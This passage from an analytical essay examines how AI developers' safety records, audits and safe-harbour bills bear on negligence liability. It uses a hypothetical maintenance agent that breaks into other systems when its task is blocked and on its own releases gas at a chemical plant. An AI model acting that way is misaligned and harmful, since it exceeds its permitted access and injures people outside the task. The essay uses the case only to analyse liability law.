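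Edelman's and Krawiec's work is relevant to AI developers, although neither was writing about them. A judge faces a similar temptation with a long system card, because it is easy to recognise as safety work and hard to evaluate. Unlike a grievance procedure, AI testing can be repeated by outsiders who have access to the model. If they get the same results, that supports the developer's findings, which the existence of a testing department would not do by itself.

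### How each side uses the record

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The neighbours' lawyers would therefore see much more than the developer chose to publish, including engineers' messages and abandoned drafts. Some documents are exempt, most importantly confidential legal advice, but a company usually cannot hide a test result by sending a copy to its lawyer.

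The rules of evidence make the record somewhat easier to use against the developer than for it. A claimant can generally use a company's own statements against it. A developer that wants to prove its care with the same documents may have to show that they were routine business records, or call the people who did the work to testify. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use a train driver's statement about an accident as a routine business record. The US Supreme Court refused to treat it as one because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railway. A developer could face the same objection if it wrote a safety report mainly to persuade a future jury.

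In one pending case, both sides rely on the same testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint, as Ramakrishnan reports, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google model. It also alleges that Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that a published scorecard showed the model had passed.

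Both accounts could be partly true. A company can run many tests in a week, and a model can pass them all. A jury would need to know what the tests covered, for example whether they included weeks of conversation with a distressed teenager. It would also need to know what the staff had hoped to learn with more time.

Florida's attorney general made a related accusation when he sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, with claims that include negligence and gross negligence. According to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings. The article advises other companies to keep thorough records of their safety reviews as their "first line of defense". This advice is sound if the records show that the company acted on its warnings, but records showing that it failed to act are the claimant's best evidence.

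If an engineer at the developer of the stolen model wrote that thieves could copy the weights in one night, and the manager replied only "after launch", the exchange would prove that the developer knew about the danger and suggest that it put its schedule first. The neighbours might then ask for punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the developer. They would usually have to prove recklessness or worse.

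If the manager instead replied that a cap would delay the engineers' work by two months, that an alarm already covered large transfers, and that she would reconsider in June, the jury might still disagree with her. But it would have evidence that she took the warning seriously, and it could test her reasons, for instance by checking whether the alarm worked.

A warning that looks obvious in court may have been one of hundreds. A company that encourages its staff to report concerns will collect more of them, including many that turn out to be wrong. If the developer received 400 warnings that year and one came true, the neighbours' lawyers will show the jury that one. The developer can fairly present the other 399, and evidence of how it decided which to investigate.

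### Viscusi's experiment with mock jurors

The manager who gave reasons has another problem if she compared the cost of the cap with the harm from a theft. The Hand formula requires that comparison, but jurors may dislike a company for making it.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this with almost 500 jury-eligible people. Each considered an account of a car accident and whether to punish the manufacturer. He examined how their answers changed when the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefit, and when that comparison placed a higher or lower value on safety.

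Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had carried out an analysis. Viscusi reports that this happened even when the analysis was sound and followed the methods that government regulators use. Participants also awarded larger sums when the company had placed a higher value on safety. Viscusi attributes the larger awards to anchoring, the tendency of people to base an estimate on a number they have just seen. A juror who wants the punishment to hurt may choose a sum well above the value the company placed on a life, so a company that valued a life at $10 million may pay more than one that valued it at $3 million.

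Viscusi thinks real juries behave in the same way, and gives two examples:

- In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The company had compared the cost of design changes with the cost of burn injuries.
- A jury in South Carolina awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan whose rear door had opened. Chrysler had considered a better latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle.

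The Chrysler case is weaker evidence than it seems. Fitting the new latch to a million vehicles would have cost $600,000, far less than the value regulators place on one life. Chrysler said the old latch posed no significant risk, but a juror who disagreed could have used cost-benefit analysis to condemn its decision, without objecting to the analysis itself. The trial judge cut the General Motors award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court overturned the Chrysler award.

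The experiment is better evidence, because a researcher can change what the company did before the accident while keeping the accident the same. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds the result unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. Ford had compared costs and benefits and decided against a change that would have cost $11 per car. People may have learned from that case to see such a comparison as callous.

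In a follow-up in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that awards depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial. Mock jurors were also unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that jurors applied negligence rules especially badly to large losses with a low probability, a category that includes most of the AI catastrophes people fear. A sample of state judges made fewer errors.

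These experiments used short accounts of accidents and did not involve AI. The 2000 results also concern punishment, so they do not show that an analysis makes a jury more likely to find a company negligent. Still, they give a developer's lawyer a reason to worry about a document that states how many deaths the company thinks a precaution would prevent and how much it would pay for it.

Viscusi argues that a company's liability should depend on the decision it made, not on whether it analysed the risk first. This fits negligence law well. A developer that rejected a worthwhile precaution was careless even if it studied the precaution carefully. Omitting a useless precaution is not a breach, even if the developer rejected it without study and was right only by luck.

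### The incentive not to investigate

A company has a reason not to look for dangers if its records of them can be used against it. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious defects of tort liability for frontier AI. A developer can use its investigations as proof of reasonable care, but they also create what he calls "attack surface" for claimants' lawyers, who may use them to help prove that the model caused the injury or to show that the developer knew of the risk. Such knowledge can lead to punitive damages.

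To illustrate the incentive, suppose a developer suspects that its model has a fault with a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm next year. A $1 million test would locate the fault, and a $7 million repair would remove it. Without the test, a victim would have a 30% chance of winning in court, because it would be hard to prove what caused the harm or what a test would have found. If the developer tested the model but did not repair it, the test report would raise the victim's chance to 80%.

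| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Do not test | 10% × 30% × $100 million = $3 million |
| Test and repair | $1 million + $7 million = $8 million |
| Test and do not repair | $1 million + (10% × 80% × $100 million) = $9 million |

A developer that cared only about money would not test, even though the expected harm to the public ($10 million) exceeds the cost of testing and repairing ($8 million). Failing to run a reasonable test can itself be negligent, but that rule only helps victims who can prove what the test would have revealed.

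Liability can also distort how a company releases a model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company keeps logs, which may let the victim of a cyberattack prove which model the attacker used. If anyone can download the weights, that proof may not exist. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the company's financial risk even though it is the more dangerous form of release, but a court may hold that the choice was negligent.

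He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most dangerous products. Regulators can order makers of cars and chemicals to test and disclose, and he sees no comparable regime for AI, though new state laws requiring some disclosure have narrowed this difference. His other reason, which is harder to answer, is that much of the expertise needed to discover the risks of frontier models is inside the companies that build them, so outsiders may be unable to find the risks if the companies don't look.

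The incentive is evidently not decisive, because OpenAI published its account of the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face attack and its findings about monitoring Astra, even though either could help a claimant. Companies may investigate because their staff insist, because customers want a reliable product, or because an accident would cost much more than a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan himself says it would be a mistake to treat frontier developers as driven entirely by narrow self-interest. But published findings are a biased sample for judging how much the incentive matters, since nobody can count the tests a company decided not to run.

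### Possible remedies

Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that legislatures could consider, though he doubts that they would be enough.

He would let courts impose extra damages on a developer that loses a case and did not discover and disclose the harm, or did not take reasonable steps to do so. In the example above, triple damages would raise the expected cost of not testing from $3 million to $9 million, making testing and repairing the cheapest choice. But the extra damages apply only if the victim wins, so the remedy is weakest when a lack of evidence makes winning unlikely. If an untested fault left the victim with a 5% chance of winning, the expected cost of not testing would be $500,000 without extra damages, and damages would have to be more than 16 times the harm before testing became the cheapest choice.

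Extra damages also do not increase deterrence when the harm already exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer may take larger risks between learning it has caused ruinous harm and the judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Another proposal would impose extra damages on developers that had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate the relevant kind of risk. This could help uncover dangers that a company's own staff prefer not to find. But the Nimrod programme also had an independent adviser, so a court would need to establish what the outsiders read and tested, not just that the company hired them.

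Independence is also hard to secure in AI. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading testing organisations and make up much of their staff, and that some may still own shares in their old employers. The organisations also rely on developers for voluntary access to models, which gives them a reason not to offend those developers. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure more than higher damages would.

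Ramakrishnan would also make officers and directors personally liable if a developer negligently caused a catastrophe without having employed such outsiders. They would be liable even if the company had gone bankrupt. Their personal wealth would cover little of the loss, so the main benefit would be deterrence. The rule would deter them less if the company's insurance paid their share. They could also satisfy it by hiring a compliant auditor, unless courts closely examined the auditor's competence and independence.

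His last proposal covers precautions that at least one comparable developer already uses. If a developer omitted one and this plausibly led to a catastrophe, it could owe penalties and its officers could be personally liable. This would give developers a strong reason to study their competitors' safety work. Once one company had adopted a precaution, the others could not protect themselves by all being slow to adopt it.

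The drawback is that the rule applies whether or not the precaution was worthwhile. If five developers each used 20 precautions that no other used, each would need to adopt another 80 to be sure of avoiding the penalty, including some that suited only a competitor's systems. A better version would excuse a developer that could show it had considered the precaution and had good reason to reject it. The rule might also lead companies to agree privately not to publish precautions that would create new obligations for all of them.

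Another approach would be to keep some safety investigations out of court, as American law does for air crashes. Claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a damages suit, but they can obtain and use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect investigators' opinions about an incident while leaving test results, earlier warnings and decisions available to claimants. If the rule protected that evidence too, the neighbours of the chemical plant might never learn that an engineer had asked for a data cap.

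Each of these remedies would probably help when the harm is moderate and the victim already has some evidence. For losses that would bankrupt a developer, or dangers that nobody outside the company can detect, Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require investigation before any harm occurs.

### Questions to put to a safety record

A judge or juror with a thousand pages of safety documents could learn more from a few questions than from the number of pages:

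- Could the result have changed a decision? If the developer had already fixed the release date and would have kept it whatever the tests showed, they are poor evidence of care. It helps if the developer wrote down what would count as a failure before it saw the results.
- How closely did the test resemble the real danger? The answer depends on the version of the model, the tools and time that the testers had, and whether anyone checked how often the model recognised the test.
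- Which hazards remained open, and who accepted them? The most useful entry in the Nimrod safety case was H73. A record that lists no unresolved dangers for a frontier model is more likely to be incomplete than reassuring.
- What happened to the warnings? The record should show who received a serious warning, what they decided and why, including when they decided to do nothing.
- Did the reviewers examine the evidence themselves? A signature from someone who read only the summary adds almost nothing, and a favourable review is worth less if the reviewer would have lost access by writing an unfavourable one.
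- Did the people who run the system help to write the record? They are the most likely to know that staff routinely switch off an alarm or share a password.
- Has anyone updated it? A security review from March may say little about servers that the developer rearranged in April.

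## Laws and bills that give safety documents legal effect

A jury can normally decide how much weight to give a safety record. A legislature can limit that discretion by fixing a document's legal effect, and lawmakers in several states have proposed this for AI.

### Obeying a statute is not a complete defence

An American company ordinarily cannot defeat a negligence claim by proving that it obeyed the law. Section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats compliance with a statute as evidence of care but allows a jury to find that reasonable care required more. Legislators usually write safety statutes as minimum standards, and they cannot foresee every situation. A developer that published every document its state demanded could still be negligent for leaving out the data cap.

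Courts sometimes treat compliance with a legal requirement as sufficient care. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin, and he developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damaged his brain. The packaging carried the required warning in English. California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not also have to warn in Spanish, because legislatures and agencies were better placed to decide which languages a label needed.

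A frontier developer would like courts to treat AI statutes the same way, but it would have trouble persuading them. This is because drug regulators had decided in detail what the aspirin label must contain, while the AI statutes now in force mostly let developers choose their own precautions.

### Four legal effects

A legislature that wants a safety document to count for more, or to make sure that it does not count for too much, can choose among four effects:

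| Effect | What the developer must show | How an injured person can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | That the document is relevant | Persuade the jury that the developer omitted a reasonable precaution |
| Rebuttable presumption | The fact that triggers it, such as a valid certificate | Disprove the presumed conclusion, sometimes to a higher standard of proof |
| Affirmative defence | That it met every condition of the defence | Show that it missed a condition or that an exception applies |
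| Immunity | That the law bars this kind of claim | Show that the claim falls outside the bar |

An affirmative defence lets a defendant win even if the claimant proves every element of negligence. Immunity can do the same, but a judge can often apply it at the start of a case. A defendant usually has to prove an affirmative defence with evidence, so the claimant's lawyers may see the defendant's internal records before the defence succeeds. The term "safe harbour" covers any rule that protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets listed conditions.

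This section compares the laws and bills by applying them to a hypothetical developer, Cedar, which sells an AI agent that maintains industrial computers. Cedar published a safety protocol and followed it. Before release, an engineer warned that the agent sometimes broke into other systems when something blocked its task. A manager assumed that an earlier repair had fixed this and closed the warning without checking. Months later the agent, acting on its own, broke into a chemical plant's control system, and escaping gas injured three hundred people nearby.

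A cheap test would have shown that the fault remained, and Cedar could have blocked the agent's access to outside control systems. The manager was careless but not reckless, because he did not know the danger was still there. Under ordinary negligence law, the neighbours have a strong case. The protocol is evidence in Cedar's favour, but the warning identified the danger and suggests the precaution that Cedar did not take.

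### California's SB 1047

Early versions of Senate Bill 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law, required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024. A developer can take reasonable care and still be unable to give any assurance about the result, particularly while the science of testing models is immature.

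The change was only partial. Most of the duties in the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) require reasonable care, but a separate clause forbids a developer to release a model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because that clause does not mention care, a developer that had tested its model competently but missed the danger might still have violated it.

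The California Legislature listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken the care the bill required:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

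The bill made all four factors "relevant but not conclusive", so it treated safety documents only as evidence. The comparison with other developers resembles the ordinary rule on custom.

Cedar would do well on the first two factors and perhaps the third. The dismissed warning would count against it on the fourth, because closing a report without checking it is poor investigation and poor risk management. The list does not mention the precaution Cedar omitted, but a court could still consider it, since none of the four factors was conclusive.

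These considerations applied to suits by California's attorney general, who could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model if a first violation caused injury or property damage. The smallest models the bill covered cost $100 million in computing power, so the maximum penalty for one of those would have been $10 million. The bill preserved other rights and remedies, so the neighbours could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim. It also required each developer to give the attorney general an assessment of the risk that following its protocol would not be enough. Cedar would have struggled to argue that its protocol was sufficient proof of safety, because it would have had to discuss in writing how the protocol might fail.

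In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi considered transparency the main thing the bill would have added to existing law. That is a fair reading, because developers already owe a duty of reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in part that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses.

### Ball's proposal and California's SB 813

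The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a stronger legal effect in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, a government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary. Certification would protect a developer from tort liability when someone else misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could withdraw the licence of a private body that neglected its work.

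Early versions of California's SB 813 followed a similar plan, with certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The law firm Pillsbury describes certification as an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 describes it instead as a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that legislators amended the bill twice that spring, which may explain the difference.

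The choice between a presumption and an affirmative defence would have decided Cedar's case. If certification had created only a presumption of reasonable care, the neighbours could have rebutted it with the engineer's warning. If it had been an affirmative defence with an exception for intentional misconduct, the neighbours would have lost, because the manager's mistake was careless but not intentional.

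Neither earlier version passed. A Senate committee held the bill in May 2025, Sen. Jerry McNerney rewrote it the following year, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. It requires a state agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, a process for designating expert AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law does not make anyone liable solely for failing to comply with such a standard.

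This clause on evidence was a late addition, among the amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) set out for a hearing on 1 July. A court would probably have admitted a competent audit as evidence even without it, so the clause mainly prevents a defendant from arguing that the audit ends the case.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raises two objections to SB 813 in its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). One is that nobody can tell which standards count as "identified". This is a real defect, because legislators removed the commission that was going to write the standards, and the bill now says only that working groups will help identify them.

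The other objection is that companies will feel pressure to buy supposedly voluntary audits because a jury may hear about them. The Alliance wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit could not independently establish negligence. The final text already has a similar provision about failing to meet a standard. Keeping the lack of an audit from the jury would go further, and would be hard to justify if most of a developer's competitors had been audited for the danger that caused the injury.

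### What an auditor must write down

A companion law, which Newsom signed on the same day, may matter more to injured people than the clause on evidence. The law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI.

An auditor's report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, the measures that would reasonably address it. It must also state whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, what the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. According to CalMatters, licensed accountants may follow their own profession's reporting standards instead.

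The law contains no clause on civil liability, but such a report could help a claimant a great deal. If an auditor had told Cedar to check closed warnings before each release, the neighbours could present that check as the untaken precaution, along with an independent expert's opinion that it was reasonable. Cedar could still show that the recommendation was too expensive or would not have helped.

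The required list of gaps should also make it harder to use an audit as proof of more than the auditor examined. If the auditor never saw the engineer's warnings, the report should show that, and the jury could then discount the report's favourable conclusions about how Cedar handled risk.

### Ohio's rebuttable presumption

The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 628* would give verification much more weight. The state attorney general would license independent organisations to verify that AI systems reduce particular risks to an acceptable level. If a verified system then injured someone through one of those risks, the law would presume that the defendant was not liable.

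The injured person could rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, which is more than the usual "more likely than not". The evidence would have to show that the defendant did one of the things on a list, and that this was a proximate cause of the injury. The list includes:

- intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct;
- obtaining verification through material misrepresentations or omissions;
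- failing to tell the verifier about newly identified risks or known weaknesses in existing safeguards;
- failing to carry out the verifier's corrective action.

The list does not include ordinary carelessness, so the bill works differently from a presumption of reasonable care, which the neighbours could rebut by proving that Cedar had been careless.

The outcome depends on what Cedar did with the warning. If it told the verifier nothing, the neighbours could rely on its failure to disclose a newly identified risk. They would also have to prove that the failure mattered, for example by showing that the verifier would have demanded a test. If the jury thought this only 60% likely, the presumption would probably stand.

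If Cedar forwarded the warning and the verifier ignored it too, the presumption would protect Cedar even though both had been careless. That is harsh on the neighbours, but the bill at least gives developers a strong reason to report bad news to someone outside the company.

The Ohio bill would also give verifiers a reason to be careful. It would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general could first allow the verifier to correct the problem. The threat of revocation works better for common accidents than for catastrophes. A verifier could collect fees for years before a rare disaster exposed its poor work, and losing its licence would then be a small penalty compared with the harm.

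A House committee heard the bill on 3 and 11 March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, testified in favour. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced as SB 3444 and supported by OpenAI, goes furthest in protecting developers. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety and security protocol, followed the protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release.

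A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. It must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that occurs with no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

If most of the three hundred neighbours' injuries were serious, Cedar would satisfy every condition. It published its documents, followed its protocol, and was careless but not reckless. The neighbours would receive nothing from Cedar, even if they clearly proved that the manager should have checked.

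Perversely, a larger disaster could reduce what a developer owes. A developer whose negligence seriously injured 99 people could owe compensation to all of them. If its model seriously injured 100 people and the property damage was limited, the bar could apply and the developer would owe nothing.

The conditions are also easy to meet. The protocol needs only high-level summaries of topics such as testing procedures, danger thresholds and security practices. It must include an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer may take when a model reaches a threshold, so the developer does not have to promise any particular action. The developer can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. The bill requires no outside audit, and the protection does not depend on the quality of the tests.

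Several provisions weaken the conditions further:

- The developer must have followed the protocol before release, but nothing says that it loses protection if it stops following it afterwards.
- The publication conditions do not apply to a model that the developer does not reasonably expect to differ materially, in capability or risk, from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.
- A developer complies with the Act if it complies with another state's substantially similar framework.

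California already requires large developers to publish similar documents. If its law counts as substantially similar, those companies would receive immunity in Illinois for something they have to do anyway, and the public would get little new information.

The bill would not necessarily cover the attack on the other chemical plant, because thieves stole the model and directed the attack, which looks like meaningful human intervention. Unless a court regarded the gas release as use of a chemical weapon, that plant's neighbours could still sue the developer for negligence. The developer would thus be better protected if its model attacked a plant unprompted than if criminals stole the model and used it for the same attack.

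The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, after the bill had missed a series of deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). The bill had not become law when the record was last checked.

### Laws that require developers to publish or be audited

Other laws require safety documents without rewarding developers for producing them. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

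Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its safety framework. The law neither creates nor removes any right of injured people to sue.

SB 53 may still affect negligence claims. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the violation caused the claimant's injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of injury. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, so a claimant could argue that doing so creates this presumption. That would be a large change from the usual rule that a company's own manual is only evidence.

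No court appears to have ruled on that argument. A developer could reply that legislators meant the law to produce transparency, not to turn each company's policies into binding standards of care. Even if courts accepted the original argument, it would not help Cedar's neighbours, because Cedar followed its published protocol.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives developers a defence against a negligence claim.

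Illinois SB 315, which is separate from SB 3444, largely mirrors California's SB 53 but would also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditors would receive all the materials they reasonably needed, assess the company's internal controls and report material departures from the law. The developer would publish a high-level summary. The Illinois legislature passed the bill in 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

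An auditor working under SB 315 might notice that Cedar's managers could close warnings without explaining why. But the audit covers the developer's compliance with the law, not the safety of its model, so a good result would be weak evidence that Cedar had handled this danger properly. The committee's account of the bill includes no protection from lawsuits.

### The European Union's defence for undiscoverable defects

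The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they took reasonable care. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An AI agent that attacks a chemical plant unprompted would very probably count as defective.

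Cedar could not defend itself by proving that it followed its protocol. It would have to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is normally when the product went on the market, but it can extend to later periods when the manufacturer still controlled the product, for instance through updates. Member states may restrict or remove this defence in some circumstances.

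The test is objective. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice considered the same defence in the previous directive. It held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced knowledge, whether or not the manufacturer had it, provided that it was accessible.

This test can be much stricter than negligence. Suppose a published method could have found a fault in a model, but would have cost $50 million to use. If the chance of such a fault was 1 in a million and it would cause $1 billion of damage, the method would have prevented an expected loss of only $1,000. A reasonable developer would not have used it, so leaving it out was not negligent. But the European defence would still fail, because the fault was discoverable.

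A developer could use its safety record to help prove that nobody could have found the defect, for example by showing that it had tried every known method. Cedar's record would instead help prove that the defect could be found, because Cedar's own engineer had noticed it.

Developers may also be unable to use the defence for risks they already know about. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge considered claims by people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but had no way to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence did not apply, because it covers unknown risks, not known risks that are hard to find in a particular item.

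By analogy, a claimant could argue that frontier models are known to behave dangerously at times, even if no test could have predicted the particular failure. A developer could answer that this is too general, because a virus in blood is one specific defect, while "dangerous behaviour" could describe thousands of unrelated faults. European courts have not settled which view applies to AI, and the English decision does not bind them.

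The directive covers only individuals, and only certain losses, mainly death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A manufacturer is not liable under it for a product it never put on the market, so people injured through the use of stolen weights from an unreleased model would have to rely on another rule.

### One careless decision under each law

Cedar's documents and its mistake are the same throughout, but the neighbours' prospects vary widely:

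| Law or proposal | Status | Likely result for the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | In force | Strong claim; the protocol is evidence for Cedar and the warning is evidence against it |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Strong claim; the attorney general could also have sought a penalty |
| SB 53, California | In force | Ordinary claim unchanged |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | Ordinary claim unchanged |
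| SB 813, California | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | Strong claim; a suitable audit would be relevant but not conclusive |
| SB 813 with certification as an affirmative defence | Abandoned | Claim fails if Cedar held a certificate |
| H.B. 628, Ohio | Proposed | Depends mainly on whether Cedar told its verifier about the warning |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Not enacted when last seen | Claim fails unless Cedar was reckless |
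| Product Liability Directive, European Union | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Strong claim without proof of carelessness |

### The case for safe harbours

A developer can usually tell before release whether it has met a list of conditions, but under ordinary negligence law it may learn whether its precautions were reasonable only after years of litigation. This uncertainty is expensive for small companies, and it may discourage developers from releasing useful products that mostly benefit other people.

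Certification also reduces hindsight bias, because a certifier examines the precautions before anyone knows what will go wrong. Unlike a jury, a certifier can employ specialists.

Perhaps the best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives developers a reason to let outsiders look for dangers. In the earlier example of a suspected fault, the developer had a financial reason not to look, because it expected to pay $3 million if it did not test and $8 million if it tested and made the repair.

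Suppose the developer also expects to pay $12 million a year for harm from its other faults. A safe harbour would cancel all its negligence liability if it paid for the test and made the repair. Joining would cost $8 million, compared with $15 million for staying out, so the developer would join and repair the fault.

The developer saves $7 million, but the public may not gain. The test and repair prevent $10 million of expected harm for $8 million, a net benefit of $2 million. But the developer no longer pays for its other faults, so it may spend less on preventing them. If the extra harm exceeds the savings on precautions by more than $2 million, the safe harbour makes things worse overall. The victims of those other faults also lose their compensation.

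A legislature could instead make audits compulsory and leave liability unchanged, as Illinois legislators did in SB 315. If that is politically possible, the legislature does not need to offer developers immunity in exchange for being audited. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties.

Compulsory audits have been hard to pass. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several California bills that lost their audit requirements or stalled, including SB 53, an earlier version of which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Supporters of safe harbours can fairly argue that a voluntary audit with a reward is better than a compulsory one that never becomes law. That argument supports a narrow reward for real scrutiny, but not SB 3444,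 which would require no audit.

### The case against safe harbours

A safe harbour can reward developers for producing documents instead of reducing risk. Once a developer has met the conditions, it gains no further legal protection by taking another precaution, even one that is cheap and would prevent a catastrophe. Under a rule like the one in SB 3444, Cedar could pay for a polished protocol and would then have little legal reason to investigate the warning.

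Private certifiers may also compete for customers by being lenient. According to GovBuddy, SB 813 lets California's verification organisations accept payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a verifier could still reasonably expect that a company would hire someone else next year if it failed the assessment. A jury can take this incentive into account under SB 813, but it would have much less room to do so if the verifier's approval were a complete defence.

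Standards can also become outdated. If a 1928 law had protected owners whose tugs carried the customary equipment, the owner of the *T.J. Hooper* would have had less reason to provide working radios. Frontier AI changes much faster than towing did. A test designed for chatbots may be a poor measure of the safety of agents that work unsupervised for days, but a developer that passed it might keep its legal protection until someone revised the rules.

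Legislators can reduce this problem. Ohio's 2018 data security law gives companies an affirmative defence to some claims over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework and conform to any revision of it within a year. AI can change a lot in a year, and the rule helps only if the framework's publisher notices a new danger and revises the framework. Under H.B. 628, verifiers could change their methods as soon as they notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the changes.

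Bankruptcy also weakens the case for immunity from claims over catastrophic harm. A developer worth $50 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so bankruptcy already relieves it of 95% of the cost. Immunity would remove the remaining 5%, and with it most of the small financial incentive that negligence law gives the developer to prevent the largest losses. Legislators can make the cost of smaller accidents more predictable without protecting developers from claims over catastrophes.

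A safe harbour is easier to defend when it covers one well-understood danger, such as outside hackers stealing model weights, and when an independent expert has examined the developer's precautions against it. The developer should lose the protection if it withheld a serious warning about that danger. Ohio's bill contains versions of all three limits. The bill's main weakness is that a developer could disclose a warning without acting on it and remain protected, as long as the verifier also did nothing. Legislators could fix this by letting an injured person rebut the presumption if they prove, by the ordinary standard, that the developer knew of the warning and unreasonably failed to act.

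## Shifting the burden of proof and imposing liability without fault

Suppose the neighbours of the plant that Cedar's agent attacked had never found the engineer's warning. They would know that the agent broke in and that gas escaped, but not what Cedar had done wrong. Courts or legislators could let a jury infer carelessness from the attack itself. They could go further and make Cedar prove that it was careful, or make it pay damages even if it was.

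### Res ipsa loquitur

A negligence claimant has two burdens. She must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in her favour, or the judge will end the case. She must then persuade the jury that the defendant was probably careless.

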